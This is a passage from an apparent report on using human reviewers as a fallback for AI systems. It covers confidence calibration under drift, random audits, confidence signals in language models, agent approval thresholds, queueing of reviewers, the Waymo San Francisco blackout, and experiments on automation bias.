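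A recent medical example shows how unreliable confidence scores affect a human fallback. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of five networks trained to judge whether thyroid nodules are malignant. The system advises for or against a biopsy, but sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or their average probability of malignancy is intermediate. Sadib and colleagues developed the system on 5,000 images, then applied it with the same thresholds to 614 images from another dataset.

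| Measure | Original dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Precision of automatic biopsy recommendations | 95.1% | 62.4% |

The routing responded to the change by sending twice the share of images to radiologists, but the remaining automatic recommendations were much less reliable. Of 221 automatic recommendations for a biopsy, about 83 were for benign nodules.

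Some of the fall in precision would have happened even if the model had performed equally well on the new images, because only 38% of them showed malignant nodules, compared with 71% of the original ones. Estimates by Sadib and colleagues for populations with less cancer imply that this difference alone would have lowered precision to about 83%. The rest of the fall, to 62%, reflects the model's worse performance. A stricter policy raised precision to 76.6% but sent 83.7% of the images to radiologists.

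A model can also be well calibrated on average and still miss the accuracy target its threshold was set to meet. Brom and Weigang set thresholds so that at least 95% of a model's automatic decisions should be correct. When they set Jev's threshold on English requests and applied it to the same requests in 51 other language versions, Jev met the target in only eight. Its expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 throughout. Jev's automatic decisions were 96.2% correct in English, 1.2 percentage points above the target, so every version in which accuracy fell by 1.2 points or more missed it. With simulated typing mistakes, Jev missed the target in nine of 12 tests, although its accuracy fell by only about one or two points on average.

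Learn then Test, a method that allows for sampling error when it picks a threshold, met its targets in all 190 of Brom and Weigang's evaluations in which the new cases came from the same population as those used to pick the threshold. But it failed in the same 43 language versions as a simpler rule. Calibration itself also worsened on a different subject, with Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.02 on everyday requests in Portuguese to 0.17 on tweets about finance.

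Operators can prepare for some of this. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as images from a new scanner or region. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated after the change than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models helped in both groups. For single models, adding unrelated pictures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, also helped. However, improving calibration after a change often made it worse on ordinary data, so this protection might make the insurer's routing worse on normal days. The study covered changes in the images and in how common each class was, so it gives little reason to expect these methods to help with a new court ruling.

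### Finding errors that the scores miss

The most dependable remedy is to have people check a random sample of confident outputs. Suppose the insurer checks 100 random claims from band A each day and raises the alarm if the model got at least four wrong. At the normal error rate of 1%, there would be a false alarm on about 1.8% of days, or roughly once every two months. If the error rate rose to 8%, the alarm would be raised on 96% of days. The checks cost $1,000 a day, less than 1% of what the hidden drift costs.

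This calculation assumes that the checkers are always right, but the insurer's reviewers are wrong on 5% of claims. If every claim is either approved or refused, the reviewers will disagree with the model on about 5.9% of band A claims on a normal day and 12.2% under hidden drift. These rates are harder to tell apart than 1% and 8%. The insurer would need to check about 300 claims a day, with an alarm at 27 disagreements, to get similar reliability. Giving each disputed claim to a second reviewer would take less work, adding about six reviews per 100 claims on a normal day. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, they will both disagree with the model on about 1.2% of claims normally and 7.5% under hidden drift, close to the true error rates.

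The sample has to come from the claims that the model decides alone. In their drift experiments, Brom and Weigang audited a random 5% of automatic decisions and gave their drift monitors only the labels from that audit, because the low-confidence cases that people had reviewed were not representative of the rest. They also calculate that an operator with no prior view of a model's accuracy needs to check at least 58 decisions and find no errors to be 95% sure that the model is right at least 95% of the time. Being equally sure of at least 99% accuracy takes at least 298 error-free checks.

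An audit shows that band A has a problem but not which claims are affected. To identify them, someone has to look at the errors and find what they have in common. Suppose the 490 additional errors in band A all come from 700 water-damage claims. If the insurer sends those 700 claims to reviewers along with band C, it is left with 348 errors a day. The total cost, including 1,700 reviews, is $86,600, about half the $172,000 it would pay if it routed by confidence alone. Routing by claim type works only when the errors fall within a category that the insurer records, and when the reviewers know the new law.

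A more automatic approach is to use a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which typically measures how far a case lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether a simple distance measure could find a network's mistakes on ordinary photographs. The distance measure had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.92 for the confidence score, and combining the two with a related measure reached only 0.88. This is evidence against replacing confidence with distance, at least for errors on ordinary photographs. But Gogulapati tested only one network and didn't include unfamiliar images, which such detectors are designed to catch. An operator could reasonably use a detector as an additional trigger for review, but it will miss concept drift in cases that look familiar.

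Disagreement between models is another possible trigger for human review. Averaging several networks improved the ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's tests, but the amount of disagreement between them isn't necessarily the best score. On their original thyroid images, Sadib and colleagues found that disagreement ranked errors less well than the confidence of the five networks' average prediction. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Five claims models trained before the court ruling would probably all refuse the water-damage claims, so there would be no disagreement to trigger a review.

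### Confidence signals in language models

A language model that writes free text doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers, so operators need a substitute for the classifier's score. The most accurate model isn't necessarily the best at declining to answer when it should. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of benchmark results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on a test of knowledge, at 79%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

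**Token probabilities.** A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. One common confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71. The score measures how likely the wording is given the preceding text, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is true.

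A confidence score based on token probabilities depends heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of the same answers from five small open models after different prompts. After the bare question, the average score was 0.15 and the AUROC was 0.57, little better than chance. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average was 0.73 and the AUROC was 0.76. An operator who edits the prompt may therefore need to reset the threshold, even if the model hasn't changed.

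**Stated confidence.** The operator can also ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. This works with any model, but some models' estimates are much better calibrated than others'. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence ranged from 0.07 for GPT-5 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Newer models are often better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models it tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points. In July, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But good calibration on one task does not reliably predict good calibration on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol on questions that required it to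 search for evidence. Almost all its answers fell in the top confidence band, where its stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%. A router that accepted answers with confidence above 95% would have missed most of those errors.

**Agreement across repeated answers.** A model's answer isn't necessarily right because the model gives it every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question in each setup. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of the largest model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Repeating a question reveals random variation, but a misconception can produce the same wrong answer 50 times. The 48% figure is out of date because GPT-4.1 is much weaker than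 current models, but the cause of the problem isn't specific to that model.

Combining signals doesn't necessarily make confidence scores reliable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the most common answer to each question and averaged the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 on tasks like those in training and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Additional training aimed at calibration reduced these errors to 0.10 and 0.18.

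A verifier checks an answer after the model has produced it. The simplest version asks the same model whether the answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True" as the confidence score. On one set of science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that this method gave a small reasoning model an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.38 for token probabilities. The scores were still far too inaccurate for setting a 10% threshold. Ding compared self-checking, stated confidence and agreement on 50 questions, but the differences were too uncertain to show which method was best.

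A separate model seems a better choice, though it may still share some of the first model's misconceptions. In an exploratory test, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. A verifier is more independent if it tests the output directly, for instance with a program that adds up the items on a repair bill. The program can catch a wrong total however confident the model is, but it can't determine whether the policy covers the repair.

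### Why agents need other triggers

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, writing letters and making payments. Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of finishing without an error is about 61%.

In practice the steps aren't independent, which creates a further problem for confidence scores. If an agent opens the wrong customer's file at the third step, it can then calculate a payment correctly from that file, with high and justified confidence in the calculation, and the payment will still be wrong. A low score may appear only after the money has been sent, or not at all.

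The cost of an error also differs far more between actions than between the claims in the earlier example. Suppose a reviewer checks an action before the agent carries it out. If p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the reviewer would stop, L the loss from a wrong action and r the price of the review, the check is worth its price when

p × d × L > r

A $10 review isn't worthwhile for a draft letter if an error would cost $5 to fix, even if the letter is certain to contain one. For an irreversible payment where a mistake would cost $50,000, and a reviewer who stops 80% of mistakes, the same review is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 0.025%, or one in 4,000. These calculations ignore delays and correct actions that the reviewer stops by mistake.

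No confidence signal described above is reliable enough to identify payments with less than a one in 4,000 chance of error. By Brom and Weigang's formula, an operator would need about 12,000 checked payments without an error to be 95% sure that the agent met this standard, and drift could invalidate the result the next day. It is simpler to require approval for every payment of this size, whatever the agent's confidence. Confidence can still help with actions of moderate cost, where the error threshold is high enough to test.

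Operators can often reduce L by making actions easier to reverse. If the insurer holds each payment for a day and can recover 90% of the money it would otherwise lose to mistakes, the expected loss falls from $50,000 to $5,000 and the threshold rises to one in 400. Saving a letter as a draft or keeping a backup of a file has the same effect. The rules about which actions need approval, like other routing rules, belong in ordinary software. They should also be selective, because people who see too many harmless requests may start to approve them by habit.

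## How many people a failing model needs

A failing model usually produces more cases that a person should review. Sometimes its confidence scores drop, so more cases fall below an unchanged review threshold, as happened with the thyroid images. In other failures the scores stay the same but errors become more common at each score, so the operator has to review cases that used to be safe to automate. The insurer does this when visible drift makes band B worth reviewing.

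### The insurer's backlog

Suppose one reviewer can handle 40 claims a day, or one every 12 minutes over eight hours. Band C then needs 25 reviewers, and bands B and C together need 75. Reviewing every claim would take 250.

If the insurer has only 25 reviewers when visible drift begins and sends them both bands, they receive 3,000 claims a day and decide 1,000. The backlog grows by 2,000 claims a day and reaches 40,000 by the end of a 20-day retraining. If the reviewers take claims in order of arrival, a customer whose claim arrives on the last day waits 40 days for a decision. Repairing the model doesn't clear the backlog, because band C alone keeps all 25 reviewers busy. Another 25 reviewers would need 40 days to clear it.

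The insurer could instead keep reviewing only band C and accept the model's errors in band B. This costs $12,000 a day more than reviewing both bands with enough people, or $240,000 over the 20 days. That is $4 for each of the 3,000 claims that would otherwise join the queue each day and wait an average of 20 days. So if a day's delay costs more than 20 cents per claim, an insurer with 25 reviewers does better to leave band B to the model.

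Under hidden drift, reviewing band B saves nothing, so the extra 50 reviewers would not help. If an audit has traced the new errors to 700 water-damage claims a day, the insurer needs 43 reviewers to cover those claims and band C. Auditing 100 to 300 claims a day takes another three to eight people.

### Why a team needs some slack

Even on normal days, exactly 25 reviewers would not be quite enough for band C. Claims arrive irregularly, and a team that has nothing to do for an hour can't use that hour later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for the average time a case waits before anyone starts on it:

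W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the team's capacity that incoming work takes up, s is the average time the team needs per case, and c is the standard deviation of that time divided by its average. The formula treats the whole team as one fast worker. Its first factor is 4 at 80% utilisation, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

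With 26 reviewers, the insurer's utilisation is 96% and the first factor is 25. The team finishes a claim about every 28 seconds, so if c is 1, the average wait is about 12 minutes. One extra person is therefore enough for ordinary fluctuations in band C, but not for a drift that triples the number of reviews.

Mistakes can also return to the team as new work. Suppose two in five of the reviewers' errors, or 2% of the claims they review, come back as disputes that take five hours each. The average work per claim rises from 12 minutes to 18, so 25 people can handle only 667 claims a day instead of 1,000. The disputes also increase c, which lengthens the wait at any given utilisation. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that an AI tool can relieve an overloaded team only if checking its output and correcting the errors that slip through take less time than doing the work by hand, so producing drafts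 faster may not be enough.

They also show mathematically that a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should check only the riskier outputs as a queue builds up, and spend less time on each of them. This result doesn't come from observing real reviewers, but it implies that scrutiny can fall during a failure without anyone being careless.

### Charging each case for the delay it causes

Chow's rule treats the price of a review as fixed. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add the cost that a new case imposes by making the queue longer. In their model, cases arrive at random and each has a risk score s. The model is in a reliability state θ, such as normal or drifting, and q cases are waiting for a person or under review. A case should go to a person when

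c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)

The left side is the expected cost of letting the model decide. On the right, c_h is the cost of a review and V is the expected total future cost, so the difference between the two V terms is the cost of having one more case in the queue.

A simplified calculation shows how large that difference can be. Suppose the insurer has a backlog of 10,000 claims that is shrinking by 500 a day, so it will be gone in 20 days. One more claim makes the queue one claim longer for those 20 days. If a day's delay costs $1 per claim, adding the claim costs $20 on top of the review, and it should go to a reviewer only when

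p × 200 > 10 + 0.05 × 200 + 20

which is when p exceeds 20%. With a backlog of 2,500, the extra cost is $5 and the threshold is 12.5%. Band B, at 13% under visible drift, qualifies with the shorter queue but not with the longer one.

Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold never falls as the queue gets longer, because each additional case costs at least as much as the one before. This effect, which they call "congestion shedding", also limits the queue's growth, since fewer new cases join as it gets longer.

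Drift has two opposite effects on the threshold. The model makes errors more often, which is a reason to lower the threshold and review more cases. But other cases also become riskier, so each place in the queue becomes more valuable, which is a reason to raise the threshold and be more selective. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls during drift if the first effect is always at least as large as the second. They describe this condition as typical of high-stakes work such as fraud detection and healthcare, where a missed error is far worse than a delay.

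The insurer with 25 reviewers is a counterexample. Under visible drift, reviewing a band C claim saves $100 on average and reviewing a band B claim saves $6. Band C claims already fill the reviewers' day, so each band B claim they take on displaces a band C claim or waits until the drift is over. The best threshold is therefore between 13% and 60%, higher than the normal 10%, even though the model has got worse. Lowering the threshold makes sense if the drift is short or the insurer has spare reviewers.

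Wang and Rachev also assume that drift raises the cost of errors most for the cases with the highest risk scores. This assumption fits visible drift but not hidden drift. Their operator knows immediately when the model starts to drift, but real operators often don't.

### When no threshold is good enough

An operator can shorten the queue by letting the model decide more cases, unless a control forbids it. Wang and Rachev therefore ask when a policy can be both safe and stable. In each reliability state, a limit on the harm from the model's errors determines the minimum number of cases that people have to review. If the long-run average of these minimums is below the team's capacity, some policy meets the limit and keeps the average queue finite. If the average is above capacity, every policy either breaks the limit or lets the queue grow indefinitely. The operator then has to hire more people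 or accept fewer cases.

The long-run average can be misleading when drift lasts for weeks. Suppose the insurer's control requires a person to review every claim with more than a 10% chance of error, and visible drift affects 20 days out of every 200. The insurer must review 1,000 claims on each of the 180 normal days and 3,000 on each of the 20 drift days, an average of 1,200 a day. A team of 35 can review 1,400 a day, so it passes the test. But during the drift its backlog grows by 1,600 claims a day, to 32,000, and takes another 80 days to clear. The team is large enough to keep the backlog from growing indefinitely, but some customers would still wait more than three weeks.

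Another option is to relax the limit. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that uses the conformal method and automatically raises the permitted miss rate α when reviews exceed the team's budget, so that fewer cases go to people. If α rises from 5% to 8%, the mathematical guarantee still holds, but at 92% instead of 95%. An operator whose control specifies 95% would then be in violation of that control because of a staff shortage, and should record the change as a violation instead of a routine adjustment.

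### Testing the simulation

Wang and Rachev compared three policies in a simulated content moderation service with ten cases a minute and five reviewers. The fixed policy used one threshold throughout. The drift-blind policy responded to the queue but always used the model's average reliability, and the optimal policy responded to both the queue and the drift. During drift, the loss from automating a case with a given risk score doubled.

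| Policy | Total cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Drift-blind | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Optimal | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The optimal policy costs 55% less than the fixed one, and on these figures about 97% of the saving comes from reacting to the queue. Reacting to drift as well lowers the cost by only another 0.95, but it cuts severe errors by almost half. An operator with limited engineering time might therefore connect its router to the queue first and to the drift monitor later.

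There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. The simulated drift lasts five minutes on average, about as long as six reviews, while the insurer's lasts 20 days, as long as 800 reviews. A queue that can absorb the simulated drift may be useless against the insurer's. The simulated reviewers are also never wrong, however long the queue. The next section covers how accurate real reviewers are.

The paper also contains inconsistencies. Wang and Rachev give the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 cases a minute each can handle only 6. They write that the fixed policy builds up massive queues, but in their results its queues are by far the shortest.

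The choice of fixed threshold is a bigger problem. Wang and Rachev report searching for the threshold with the lowest cost, but their parameters imply that another would cost much less. If the costs are per minute, as the figures suggest, letting the model decide everything would cost about 64, so a policy that costs 58.37 must make little use of its reviewers. Its average queue of 0.22, which includes cases under review, corresponds to reviewing fewer than 3% of cases. A threshold at a risk score of 0.3 would send people 42% of cases, or 4.2 a minute, which is within their capacity. By the standard formula for a queue with five servers, the total cost would be about 23. That is lower than the reported cost of the optimal policy, so the parameters and the results cannot both be correct.

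The proofs don't depend on the simulation, and the basic argument for taking the queue into account still holds. But the simulation is poor evidence of how much an operator would save by doing so, or of whether the queue matters more than the drift.

### Too few reviewers all the time

On large social networks, reviewers are scarce even when the model works normally. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. If each reviewed 4,000 posts a month, around 200 per working day, together they would cover 0.1% of posts. If the model drifted so that one more post in a thousand needed review, the work would double and require another 15,000 people.

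Hiring on this scale in the middle of a failure is unrealistic, so the platform has to choose which posts to leave to the model. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule much like Wang and Rachev's. It sends a post to a person only if the harm that a review could prevent over the post's remaining life, multiplied by a weight, is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, the rule did better than methods that ignored congestion. Lykouris and Weng, too, assume that reviewers always recognise a harmful post.

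They also point out that a router that considers only the current post will assign too few reviews whose main value is to provide labels for later decisions. They therefore put such posts in a separate queue, which has priority but never holds more than one post at a time. For a similar reason, the insurer should continue its random audits when its reviewers are overloaded, even though cancelling the audits would free a few people.

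### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco and overloaded the remote agents who assist Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo (2026) described the incident in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the answer, which usually takes seconds.

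Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Some traffic lights were already out at noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 PM, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

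Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, using the regulator's definition of a stop in which a car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. The count can include cars held up by ordinary congestion as well as by dark traffic lights or slow agents.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but only 829 cars were in the area. The figure appears to be a count of stops, at almost two per car. The accounts agree on retrievals, as the city's figure of at least 63 is just under 4% of the 1,593 stops.

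The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm they caused. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, so people trying to get a car moved had to wait. In one case, city officials waited almost an hour for a response.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's first explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, supports this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

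The order in which agents answer requests may matter too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor handling of excess requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. Some stopped cars were blocking others, so an agent who helped the car at the front might free several at once, but a system that treats each car separately would not give that car priority.

### How many agents were there?

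Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were on duty that evening. At a hearing on 9 January, it declined to say how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the count of stops three weeks later, but in March it still refused to tell city supervisors the ratio of agents to cars.

The best available figure comes from a February 2026 letter Waymo sent to US senator Edward Markey, who had asked driverless vehicle companies about their remote staff. Waymo wrote that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The ratio may have been different on the night of the blackout, and not every agent could handle every request, because Waymo matches each request to an agent with the right certification.

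One agent for 43 cars can be enough when each request takes seconds and the cars need help at different times. A blackout makes many cars ask at once. If all 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment, and all 70 agents had been free, each answering one every 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about six minutes. Some cars would also ask again at the next dark intersection.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in large batches. In their model, a single car creates the batch by asking many people about possible situations ahead, but they note that a rapid burst of separate requests is similar. They increase the number of staff in proportion to the size of the batch. A centre that planned only for its average workload would fall behind whenever a large batch arrived. They still found remote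 support much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car, so sharing staff still makes sense if the centre plans for bursts.

### Reducing the demand for help

Waymo's changes after the blackout mostly reduce or reorganise the demand for agents. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, so its cars have more context and ask for fewer confirmations. At a city hearing in March, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

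Asking for fewer confirmations has the same effect as raising the threshold for review, so it is safe only if the cars would usually have been right anyway. Waymo's letter to Markey offers some evidence that they would, stating that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. Those requests added to the agents' work without much benefit. But the letter describes requests in general and doesn't state how often a car at a dark intersection would have made a mistake without help.

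Other companies' letters describe different protections. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, monitors how busy its agents are and can call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or make fewer cars available. The last option limits demand, as Wang and Rachev recommend when a team is too small. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires a truck to remain safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. This makes waiting less dangerous, though it doesn't shorten the queue. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose contact with the agents, but during the blackout some waited at intersections for a reply that was only delayed.

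California's regulators have responded with rules about response times and procedures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Each company has to work out how many people it needs to meet that limit. The limit is hardest to meet during a surge, so a good average response time on ordinary days would be weak evidence of compliance in a blackout.

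The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during operational disruptions, and in August allowed the company to expand its service. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists incident response teams, operational mitigations and communication with riders among the procedures Waymo described. San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the blackout and the risk that stopped cars would block its buses and trolleys. The commission's staff rejected the objection as outside their review because the Department of Motor Vehicles oversees whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

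Waymo cars contributed to gridlock in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) does not attribute this to a shortage of remote agents, so it is unclear whether the changes made after December had failed. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to require proof that driverless fleets can handle large-scale incidents. He also asked it to require a working override for public safety staff, after reports that the existing one had not worked as designed.

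## How accurately people review during and after a model failure

The insurer example has so far assumed that reviewers are wrong on 5% of the claims they examine, however badly the model performs. In practice, the model's performance affects theirs, because they often see its answer before they give their own. During a failure, the main danger is that they accept the model's wrong answers. Afterwards, they may trust it too little and overturn correct ones.

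### How the model's errors become the reviewer's

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. To see what it does to the insurer, suppose that approval and refusal are the only possible decisions on a claim. The model gets a share p of the reviewed claims wrong. If reviewers accept a share m of its wrong answers and overturn a share f of its right ones, their own error rate is

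q = p × m + (1 − p) × f

Suppose reviewers accept 20% of the wrong answers in band C and overturn 0.5% of the right ones. On a normal day, when p, the share of the model's answers that are wrong, is 23%, the reviewers get 5.0% of the claims wrong. Under visible drift, p rises to 60% and their error rate rises to 12.2%, although they check as carefully as before.

The insurer could instead hide the model's answer from reviewers. Its errors would no longer mislead them, but they would also lose its help on the 77% of band C claims that it normally gets right. Their accuracy could still fall if the drift brought in claims that are also harder for people.

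### Experiments with wrong answers

The value of m can be far above 20%. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

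| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped, since the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions rather than between working with and without the system. An error rate of 12 in 40 (30%) would be high for a medical product in ordinary use, but it is not far from the 23% in the insurer's band C.

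Training people to be critical of AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and their preferred diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and their preferred diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without deliberate errors, the second group's accuracy on the other three was about 62%.

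According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and people defer to a system more when its output is hard to check. Both findings are a problem for an operator that fills a sudden shortage of reviewers with whoever is available. Showing reviewers the model's reasons does not reliably help, because explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

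A low rate of harm from a working model is weak evidence about a failing one, though it looks much more reassuring than the results above. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists were more accurate with AI assistance than without it, and did harm by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That total includes the observations in which the AI was right. If a model were wrong 1% of the time and pathologists accepted a fifth of its errors, the figure would also be 0.2%, and it would rise with the model's error rate.

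Outside medicine, people often override algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing such advice. In another study, judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Whether overriding helps seems to depend on what the person knows. Details such as a defendant's housing and the aggravating circumstances helped researchers predict the decisions of judges who did better than the algorithm, but made predictions less accurate for judges who did worse.

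The most encouraging evidence comes from a screening tool in use at a child welfare hotline, which had displayed some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was incorrect, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers had also heard the caller's account, which may have helped them notice that a score made no sense. An insurance reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and its answer lacks this kind of additional information.

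### When the model withholds its answer

Most routing calculations, including the insurer's, assume that people decide deferred cases as if the model didn't exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. They treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was likely to mislead them about at least one condition. One group of clinicians saw all the predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones. The table covers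 only decisions about conditions for which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The misleading prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their normal level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong answers. They may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily.

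Overall accuracy was 55% with deferral and 62% with no AI. This difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by only two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the smaller increase.

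Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to a real router. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison. The study also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and hid every wrong one. A router with only confidence scores would show some wrong predictions.

The findings matter most when a case involves several decisions. If the insurer's model judged both whether a policy covers the damage and how much to pay, it could defer the coverage decision to a reviewer but still show them the payment. The reviewer might then take the payment as a sign that the claim was valid. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, which showed people either all of the model's answers or none, found that deferral could reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Hiding all the model's answers on a claim that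 goes to a person would therefore be safer.

### Watching a system and answering its questions

Much of the research on people as a fallback comes from aviation and process control, where a person watches a machine and has to notice when it goes wrong. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

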